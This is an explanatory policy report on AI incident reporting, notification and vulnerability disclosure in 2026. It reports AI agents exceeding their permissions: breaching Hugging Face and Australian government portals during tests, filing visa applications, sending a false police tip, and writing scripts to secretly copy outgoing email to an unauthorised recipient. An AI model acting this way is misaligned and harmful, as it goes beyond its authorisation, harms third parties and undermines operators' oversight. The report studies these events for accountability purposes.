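On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must report incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. President Trump set up this task force in the autumn ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). The task force called the requirement a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to an Axios report cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The announcement specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

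The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) explains that this began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, got the job of building a system through which developers would report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Developers had therefore been ordered to report before the system existed. According to a White House account that Stan cites, participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

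A company that ignored the order might face consequences under older laws, but these are poorly suited to such cases. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to prove when an agent acts without instructions. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also found no clear answer in existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards. The FTC would probably have an easier case against a developer that had publicly promised secure testing than against one that had said nothing.

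On 16 October, the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing (NSA, 2026). According to Hoefer's description of the document, a *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The definition covers incidents even if nobody outside the company notices any effect, but excludes those caused mainly by an attacker's hidden instructions.

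A *control near miss* is an event that did not become an incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. A disclosure by OpenAI on 18 November seems to fit. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. No email went to that recipient, so no state incident law would cover this. Yet other developers could learn from the scripts what to look for, and OpenAI suspected that training meant to make models resist malicious instructions had contributed to the behaviour.

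The federal definition is based on what the model did, while the state definitions are based mostly on how much damage followed. The visa applications appear to be a control incident under the federal definition but not an incident of any kind under the state ones. The broadest American definition is therefore in a non-binding document. Under the practices, besides reporting an incident, companies should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

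Progress since then has been slow. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that Michael told a meeting on 12 November about progress towards national reporting standards. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the resulting dates as 31 December for hiring an external auditor and 31 January for minimum internal standards and a first board committee meeting, with none for a reporting system.

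### When a company gains by reporting

Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company *R*, in lawyers' fees, bad publicity and lawsuits. If it stays silent, there is a chance *p* that somebody finds out, and being found silent costs *S*. Silence then costs *p* × *S* on average, so the company gains by reporting when

*R* < *p* × *S*, or equivalently *p* > *R* / *S*.

If a company would lose 10 units by reporting a dangerous capability or incident and 40 if it were found to have stayed silent, it gains by reporting only when the chance of discovery exceeds 10/40, or 25%. If it would lose only 4 by reporting, that threshold falls to 10%. The government could also lower the threshold to 10% by raising the loss for silence to 100 and leaving the loss from reporting at 10.

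These numbers are illustrative, and companies don't decide by money alone, but the rule helps show which warnings are most likely to go unreported. An agent that breaks into another company leaves traces there, so *p* may be high. If an agent writes a malicious script inside the developer's own network and never runs it, perhaps five employees know, so *p* is probably lower. The incentive to report is therefore weakest for near misses and test results, which could warn people before anyone is hurt.

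In California, fines alone give companies little reason to report incidents. If a company that stays silent has a 25% chance of being found out, a $1 million fine costs it $250,000 on average, which is little compared with the cost of delaying a product launch. In Europe, a fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion, so even a 1% chance of paying it costs €6 million on average. Neither fine applies to incidents outside the legal definition. A company that stays silent about one of those mainly risks damage to its reputation, lawsuits and angry officials.

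A better report also exposes the company to more risk. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, is exactly what a plaintiff or prosecutor needs. Gold Eagle is a federal programme in which companies voluntarily share newly discovered software flaws and information about model behaviour. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly expected companies to hold back if sharing exposed them to lawsuits, competition law or embarrassment.

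In October, the administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). In November, however, the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and possibly longer, according to an unnamed official cited by Bloomberg. The limit was reportedly meant to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Bloomberg's account appears in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Semafor had reported on the meeting earlier.

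Other accounts differ on who would get relief. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief from enforcement for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. CNA reported that the meeting discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could come forward without fear of legal consequences. On that reading, a bank hacked by an AI agent would get relief, but the agent's developer would not. The bank's report would still be useful, because it would make the developer's failure to report more likely to be discovered. The bank's customers could also still sue, because the recommendation is addressed to federal agencies.

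A federal law that has shielded companies sharing information about cyber threats since 2015 offers some older evidence on whether legal protection produces reports. CNA reported that the law was due to expire in December 2026 and that industry considers it a key pillar of collective defence. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that the law's protections and its automated sharing system failed to deliver what Washington had promised. The law mainly concerns technical data about attackers, which is less embarrassing for a company to share than an account of its own model's misbehaviour. If protection brought disappointing results even for that data, it may not be enough for AI incidents.

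### The aviation model and its limits

For half a century, American aviation has protected people who report mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA flight descended too early on its way into Washington Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which can't punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

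Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove names and other identifying details, look for hazards and alert those who can fix them. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension for anyone who reported within ten days, did not act deliberately and had no violation in the previous five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

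The current arrangement for AI developers is closer to the one that pilots distrusted. The October practices set up channels to NIST and the two security agencies, and NIST, like NASA, cannot fine anyone. But Andrew Ferguson, one of the four leaders of the task force that demands reports, also chairs the FTC. Shorouk News reported that the FTC had prepared the way for legal action against AI companies days after the companies signed the White House accord. A company's lawyer would surely ask whether Ferguson will see what the company tells Michael.

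Copying NASA's aviation reporting system for AI would be difficult. NASA receives reports from many people, so a report without names could have come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, and a detailed description of an incident would often reveal which one was involved. The aviation system also protects pilots from losing their licences, while the relief under discussion for AI would protect companies from paying for harm they may have caused.

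The main objection to such relief is that it weakens accountability. Suppose the company for which reporting costs 10 and being found silent costs 40 has a 50% chance of being discovered. Silence would cost it 20 on average, so it would do better to report even without relief. If the government cuts the cost of reporting to 4, it gets no extra report, and the company pays 60% less for having had the incident, which gives it less reason to prevent the next one. In this example, relief changes the decision only when the chance of discovery is between 10% and 25%. Below 10%, the company stays silent even with relief.

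A government can reduce this problem by barring prosecutors from using what a company writes in its report, while still letting them act on evidence from elsewhere and letting victims claim compensation. It could also limit this protection to near misses, which have no victims to compensate, and to companies that report quickly. According to Hoefer, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank, recommends extending reporting rules to near misses and finding ways to encourage early and candid reports. Officials would have to interpret the number of reports carefully, because an increase may mean that companies have become more honest rather than that models have become more dangerous.

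### Employees who report

Employees who speak up make incidents more likely to be discovered, and protecting them does not reduce what an incident costs the company. California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company and send them monthly updates on its response. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a confidential online reporting channel. Anthropic's draft bill also includes whistleblower protection, according to Baker Botts.

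California's AI whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who saw a model filing visa applications would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations of the law. But if the episode is not a critical safety incident, the company breaks no reporting rule by not disclosing it, so the engineer may have no violation to report.

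## Telling the organisations an AI system has affected

A developer that has reported an incident to a government may not have told the organisation whose systems its model entered. That organisation may need the news most, because it can fix the vulnerability, search its logs and replace its passwords. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turned out to have entered or misused other organisations' systems during training or testing, and often only the developer could tell the owner. According to Business Standard, the White House's October order also required companies to notify the affected parties.

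### How long each notice took

| Case | Event | Developer found out | Organisation heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July, 7 days after the attack ended | Detected the attack itself | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August, at most 54 days later | 10 September, at least 29 days later | 24 September, 14 days later |
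| False murder tip (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 | 28 September, 72 days later | 7 October, 9 days later | 9 October, 2 days later |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September 2026, about 13 and 4 months later | 8 October, roughly 2 weeks later | 9 October, 1 day later |

A technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the date OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack. The Medicare dates come mostly from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the Philadelphia police's dates for the tip.

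Press accounts usually put the whole Medicare delay at 84 days, as in Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). That figure is the number of days from 18 June, the date in San Francisco, to 10 September, the date in Canberra. The delay was 83 days if both dates are taken from the same city's calendar.

The visa forms are harder to date. Hoefer dated them to "May and August" without giving a year, which most readers would take to mean 2026. But PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who dated 19 applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. PJ Media is an opinion outlet, but its numbers add up to the 20 that a department spokesman confirmed in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. If the official was right,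 Anthropic took more than a year to discover most of the forms, by far the longest delay in the table.

### Months without detection

Hugging Face is the only organisation in the table that detected the intruder on its own. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected, contained and disclosed the attack the week before OpenAI named its own models as the source.

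Hugging Face's disclosure also led indirectly to the warning that Australia received. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed earlier training and test runs to look for other victims. According to its statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it found the Medicare access through this review in mid-August. If Hugging Face had missed the attack or kept quiet about it, Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, might have waited much longer for a warning.

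Anthropic also found its cases by looking back through transcripts, a review it began in July. It started with cybersecurity tests in which the model should have had no internet access, then moved on to tests where the model was deliberately given access. It looked for serious incidents before milder ones. This order was sensible, but it meant Anthropic reached the visa forms and the murder tip last. The recipients had little chance of noticing first. The State Department did not process the forms because they were incomplete, and a spam filter stopped the tip before any investigator saw it.

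Philadelphia's police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days. Anthropic was unaware of the tip for the first 72 days and aware of it for the last 9, and these two periods need different remedies. If a law had required Anthropic to tell the police within 72 hours of finding the tip, they would have heard after 75 days. The same rule would have cut the Medicare delay from 83 days to 57, but faster detection would have shortened both delays more.

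When an outside company helps to run a test, it can be unclear who should monitor it. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. A follow-up letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asks whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the logs. The signatories had asked the same questions on 10 August and complained that Anthropic had not answered them.

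### Waiting for a complete investigation

OpenAI recorded the Medicare access internally by 12 August but kept investigating for another four weeks before it told anyone in Australia. Fischer and Presta reported that OpenAI later admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The flaw remained open until Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, so anyone else who found it could have used it for at least 34 days after OpenAI knew about it.

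The agencies also heard at different times. OpenAI found all four Australian cases in its mid-August review, but Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reported three notification dates:

- Services Australia and Victoria's health department heard on 10 September.
- The crime statistics bureau in New South Wales heard on 18 September.
- The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare heard on 24 September, the day Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare breach.

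The institute's case looks the least urgent, since OpenAI's agents failed to get past its access controls and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. Victoria's was more urgent because agents there had used an exposed access key, which a stranger could also have used.

OpenAI's notice to Services Australia was late, and it was also wrong on one of the points that mattered most for the agency's defence. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords and keys. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. In its public apology on 28 September, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to replace its passwords.

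OpenAI had acted much faster in July. It published preliminary findings on Hugging Face on 21 July, one day after it worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, and said it wanted to help defenders understand what had happened. In that case the victim had already gone public. Nobody in Australia knew about the Medicare access, so OpenAI faced no outside pressure to hurry.

### An email to a public inbox

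OpenAI's notice to Services Australia arrived at 2.42am on 10 September, in an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the message at 2.12pm on 11 September, 35 and a half hours after it arrived. They began checking the reported flaw on Monday 14 September and confirmed it the next day with the help of penetration testers, specialists who try to break into systems to find weaknesses. At 5.26pm staff told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and the portal went offline at 6pm.

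Many critics focused on OpenAI's use of a public email address. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'* points out that such an address is a legitimate route for an ordinary person who spots a flaw, but an odd one for a company reporting its own model. The choice of address was careless and added a delay of about a day and a half, but OpenAI had already waited at least 29 days before sending the email.

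The email's wording may have caused more delay than the address it was sent to. OpenAI began by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability" it had found while reviewing its models' activity. Staff treated the message much like any other tip, first checking whether the flaw was real, and they rated the incident as low impact. The email did explain that a model had run instructions on the server and created a small test file there. If OpenAI had begun with that, a reader might have understood sooner that somebody had already used the flaw.

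Part of the delay happened inside the Australian government. Albanese's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all learned of the break-in on 19 September, nine days after the email. The institute found out only after someone in the minister's office texted the agency's security chief to ask whether he had involved the institute. He replied that his team had focused on verifying and fixing the problem. That was a reasonable priority, but the institute might have recognised that an AI agent breaking into a government server was more than a low-impact website flaw.

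OpenAI had contacts in Australia, including a local team that the Signals Directorate reached on 16 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September. Marles said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. But OpenAI seems to have lacked an agreed way for its security team in San Francisco to reach someone in Canberra at any hour.

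### Gemini and the journalist's question

Google's case is missing from the table because the published delay can't be divided in the same way. Fischer and Presta wrote that Google's model Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Accounts of this delay can differ and all be correct, because they may measure it between different events. The delay could start with the hack, with the laboratory's discovery of it, or with the day Google learned of it. If Google learned three weeks after the hack, for example, it was silent for only about five weeks of the nearly two months between hack and publication. The delay could also end when the three companies heard, which might have been long before the public did. "Nearly two months" therefore can't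 be compared with the 83 days in the Medicare case, which ended when the affected agency received a notice.

The delays before the public heard are easier to compare. Australians learned about the Medicare access 97 days after it happened, and the public learned about the murder tip after 83 days. If Google's two months began with the hack, the public learned about Gemini sooner than about either. The criticism of Google is therefore more about why it disclosed the case than how long it took. When a company discloses only after a reporter calls, outsiders have reason to suspect other cases that no reporter has heard about. But if Google had already told the three companies, those best placed to repair the damage knew, and its silence mainly affected other organisations that could have checked for similar intrusions.

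The affected organisation may also want to avoid publicity. Anthropic withheld names in its October report at the request of some of those involved, according to Business Standard. In Canberra, ministerial staff worried that OpenAI would publish before the government was ready, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to promise not to publish without mutual agreement.

### OpenAI's apology and promised changes

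OpenAI published its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September. It said that its models had accessed the websites in unauthorised ways and that it should have responded better. It called the episode "a new kind of cyber incident".

Most of the changes were meant to prevent or detect such incidents. OpenAI said it had expanded its monitoring and blocked live internet access in the affected research environments, where models now read saved copies of web pages. It claimed its current systems would have caught the Medicare access and alerted staff to review it urgently. An outside evaluator could check this by giving a model the same task and a decoy portal. OpenAI also paused tool-use training and evaluation for its most capable models.

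OpenAI's main promise on notification was a taskforce of Australian experts who don't work for the company. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* describes the taskforce's focus as better notification and coordination with government. Stanciuc reported that the taskforce would propose improved reporting rules before the end of the year. OpenAI also offered Australian governments and businesses credits from a $1 billion cyber defence fund. These may help them find vulnerabilities but won't provide notification when a model has exploited one.

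Parliament's AI committee had wanted to question Altman. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI instead offered its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who told the committee on 6 October that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat. After the apology, OpenAI added the New South Wales parks service to the list of affected bodies. A model had probed the service's fire-history database for information that the service did not mean to expose.

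OpenAI had separately announced a faster way of publishing cases in which its models misbehave. According to Refresher's Czech report *ChatGPT skrývá vlastní chyby. Společnost OpenAI o problému nyní promluvila*, it plans to disclose some of them before it knows the cause. An email among the tabled documents gives the timetable as the press had reported it: six business days for incidents ready for disclosure and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before Services Australia got its email. But the timetable applies to publication, and OpenAI could have decided that the Medicare case needed more than a minor investigation.

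### Early notice and the risk of false alarms

An early notice lets the recipient contribute to the investigation. OpenAI had its model's transcripts, but Services Australia had the server's logs and used them to check whether the model had done more than OpenAI reported. Organisations often delete old logs to save space. If an agency kept its logs for 60 days, a notice on day 54 would leave six days to save the relevant ones, while a notice on day 83 would arrive after they had been deleted.

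Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and a false alarm may lead an agency to take a public service offline and pull its security staff away from other work. Suppose that a false alarm wastes 5 days of an agency's staff time, and that hearing about a real intrusion a month late does as much harm as losing 100 days. Early notice is then worthwhile on average if 100 × *q* is greater than 5 × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that the intrusion is real. That holds whenever *q* is above about 5%. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had already documented the Medicare access, so *q* was presumably far higher.

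The argument for holding back notices is stronger in borderline cases, because there could be many of them. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If one run in ten million resembled the failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare, every billion runs would produce 100 notices, most of them about attempts that failed. A developer could reasonably send those notices in batches and telephone only when a model has got into an organisation's systems.

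An early notice with few details is also harder to verify. A stranger's message about a security flaw in a government server could be a scam, and staff must spend longer checking it if it contains little evidence. Agreeing on a contact in advance would remove much of this work, so it helps more with early notices than with complete ones.

Partial statements can confuse the public even when officials know more. On 24 September, Albanese said that the model had written files to an internal server, while OpenAI's published account mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. Novaknown concluded that the established facts were narrower than the word "hack" suggested. OpenAI had told Services Australia about the test file two weeks before Albanese's statement, but it did not publicly confirm that the model had written files until four days after it. A developer can avoid most of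 this confusion by privately giving the affected organisation its preliminary findings, marking what it has not yet checked, and agreeing with the organisation on what to publish.

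## Advance warning to deployers and software defenders

The Australian agencies needed to hear from OpenAI because its model had already been inside their systems. A developer that discovers a new hacking ability in its model can also warn people before anyone attacks them. But the details that help a company close a gap in its defences can also help an attacker find it, so the developer has to decide whom to tell first. The usual practice in software security is to tell the people who can repair the flaw, give them time to do so, and then tell everyone else.

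### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, the day it announced Mythos Preview. The programme lets selected organisations use the model to search software for *vulnerabilities*, flaws that an attacker could exploit. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, had advised colleagues in March not to release the model yet, according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*. Anthropic said in its 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. It also expected other developers to have equally capable models soon, so it wanted defenders to start early.

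Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. The project had about 50 partners by May, and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations. Many of the early partners make software that other people run. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small bank gets the fix through a normal update, even if its staff don't know about Mythos Preview.

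By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found about 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and repaired 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Mozilla's figure is the best evidence that partners acted on what they found, because Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 had been repaired.

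### How a software flaw reaches someone who can repair it

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Their *maintainers*, the people who look after the code, are often volunteers. Anthropic couldn't repair the projects itself, so it used *coordinated disclosure*. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out its rules, which follow roughly these steps:

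1. The finder checks that the flaw is real. Anthropic usually passes a suspected flaw to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce it and rates its severity.
2. The finder privately sends the maintainers a report, with a suggested repair if possible.
3. The maintainers reply. If they don't, the finder asks an outside coordinator for help.
4. The maintainers write and release a repair, called a *patch*. If they are making progress but need more time, Anthropic may give them another 14 days.
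5. Users install the patch while the finder holds back the full technical details.
6. The finder publishes the details. If the deadline has passed without a patch, it normally publishes anyway, so that users can protect themselves in some other way.

Without a deadline, a company could leave an embarrassing flaw unfixed for years. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* announced much shorter deadlines for flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027.

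| Rule | Until the end of 2026 | From 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a high- or critical-severity flaw after | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publish any other flaw after | 90 days | 45 days |
| Publish a flaw that attackers are already using after | 7 days | 7 days |
| Ask a coordinator for help if nobody replies within | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between the patch and the full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

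### How many flaws maintainers repaired

Anthropic publishes running totals for its open-source scans. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, has a copy of the May totals for reports and repairs. The November totals come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| Total | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
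| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, Anthropic had reported only 13% of the suspected flaws. Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reports they received, so most warnings reached a person, but far fewer had led to a repair. By 22 May, maintainers had repaired 14% of the high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them (75 of 530), compared with 6% of all reported flaws.

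People's time was the main constraint on both reviewing suspected flaws and patching them. Anthropic said on 8 October in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

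The 12% probably understates how often maintainers repaired real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some may have been false alarms that needed no repair. Many reports were also recent, so maintainers had less time to act on them. But a released patch protects only the users who install it, and Anthropic doesn't count installations.

The security company VulnCheck counted fewer repairs. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, the list behind the dashboard. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the rest of Garrity's breakdown, including 4,866 flaws reported but not marked as fixed. These add up to 5,083 reports, close to the dashboard's 5,087, so the two sources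 largely agree on how many flaws Anthropic reported but not on how many were fixed.

Anthropic's definitions don't explain the gap, but repairs may appear in the ledger late. Garrity traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and projects usually publish such an entry when they release a patch, so the ledger's 217 is probably too low. Even if the dashboard's figure of 629 is right, maintainers had repaired fewer than one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

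### When the recipient has to check the warning

In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends AI-written reports to maintainers who ask for them, without human review. This gets warnings out faster, but maintainers have to sort the real ones from the false ones. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a trial in which security testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical, from 48 projects. They judged 85 suitable for disclosure, 11 genuine but already known or repeated, and one invalid.

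Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had a much worse experience. He received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by 6 November. According to Poireault, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. VulnCheck reported that the other nine had no verdict yet.

Both results can be right. Stenberg's reports concern one project, and he knows which inputs curl is supposed to trust. An outside tester may confirm that code misbehaves without knowing that no attacker could reach it. Anthropic's headline accuracy of 94% has the same weakness, because it counts flaws as real even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix them. Maintainers' verdicts would be a better measure of whether the warnings are worth reading.

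Good evidence makes a warning quicker to check. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software, told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working demonstration, because an engineer can verify the flaw right away.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports. This limit is sensible because more reports won't help a volunteer who is already behind on them. But it also makes a project with too few people to fix its known flaws unlikely to hear about new ones early. In August, Anthropic set up a fund of $35 million in credits for its models, which could help such projects more directly. The Next Web (2026) reported that the fund would pay for patching widely used software, automating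 that work, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack.

### Banks, governments and organisations left out

Until May, Glasswing's terms required partners to keep findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). For example, a partner bank that found a weakness in a payments product would not have been free to warn rivals that used the same product. An Anthropic spokeswoman said that partners had originally asked for the confidentiality agreements, Tech Brew reported. That is understandable, because few companies want others discussing flaws in their software before they have fixed them.

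Anthropic then changed the terms to let partners share findings with other companies, regulators, maintainers, the press and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that British banks had received a briefing on Mythos earlier in May. It adds that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies. American, British, European and Australian authorities were among those monitoring the matter together.

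A briefing is less useful to a supervisor than access to the model is to a partner. As a partner, JPMorganChase could run the model on its own code and get a list of flaws to fix. A supervisor that hears about flaws in financial software can ask hundreds of banks what they are doing about them, but it still depends on others to find the flaws.

The American government also had access. An official told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Siasat Daily, that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems through Glasswing. The model identified vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, had told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". An agency that heard only Warner's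 account would expect a far worse problem than the official described. The official's account is also more useful to defenders, because a flaw that has been found calls for a different response from one that has been exploited.

Nobody seems to have compared break-ins at partner organisations with break-ins elsewhere, so the harm that exclusion did to everyone else is hard to establish. The clearest harm was lost time. Kimi K3 appeared in July, so organisations invited in June had a much shorter head start than the launch partners. Organisations that never joined had to wait for other people's patches or search for flaws with weaker models.

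Weaker models were still useful, and Anthropic acknowledged that publicly available ones could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool for business customers, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with the help of Claude Opus 4.7. They worked faster than the open-source maintainers, largely because they were repairing their own code and did not have to go through coordinated disclosure. More than 100 security specialists wrote in June that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, exclusion disadvantaged a well-staffed company less than the publicity suggested. A company without security engineers would have struggled to use either kind of model.

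By August, excluded organisations could get some of the benefit without direct access to the model. SecurityWeek reported that Claude Security had begun using Mythos 5 for its scans. Customers receive a description of each flaw in code they own, its severity and a suggested repair, but cannot give the model other instructions.

Garrity is more sceptical about the overall danger. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he traced to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the alarm was exaggerated, because the number would also be low if early warnings had let maintainers repair the flaws before anyone could use them. The count also leaves out undetected attacks.

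### How long to keep a flaw secret

Anthropic shortened its deadlines because it thinks flaws now stay secret for less time. If one model can find a flaw, another probably can too. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it was seeing more flaws discovered independently by others, but it didn't say how many.

The ledger can't show how often outsiders find the same flaws as Anthropic. VulnCheck counted 2 duplicates in it in September and 1,670 in November, and Garrity connected the rise with other people finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Flaws already known elsewhere belong among the 419 withdrawn entries, which also include ordinary corrections.

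A simple calculation shows why the rate matters. If someone else finds a given flaw after *T* days on average, at a constant rate, the chance that somebody has found it within *d* days is

1 − e^(−*d*/*T*).

If someone else would take an average of 300 days to find the same flaw, the chance that they find it is 26% within 90 days and 10% within 30 days. If better models cut the average to 60 days, these chances rise to 78% and 39%. These illustrative numbers show that a 90-day wait can go from fairly safe to very risky as discovery gets faster, although the other finder may be another defender.

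The shorter deadline helps only if maintainers meet it. If they release a patch on day 30 instead of day 90, they cut the second risk from 78% to 39%. If they miss the deadline, publication on day 30 reveals an unpatched flaw to attackers. Anthropic wrote in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 by then, and the easiest patches tend to come first, so the average for all 530 will probably be longer.

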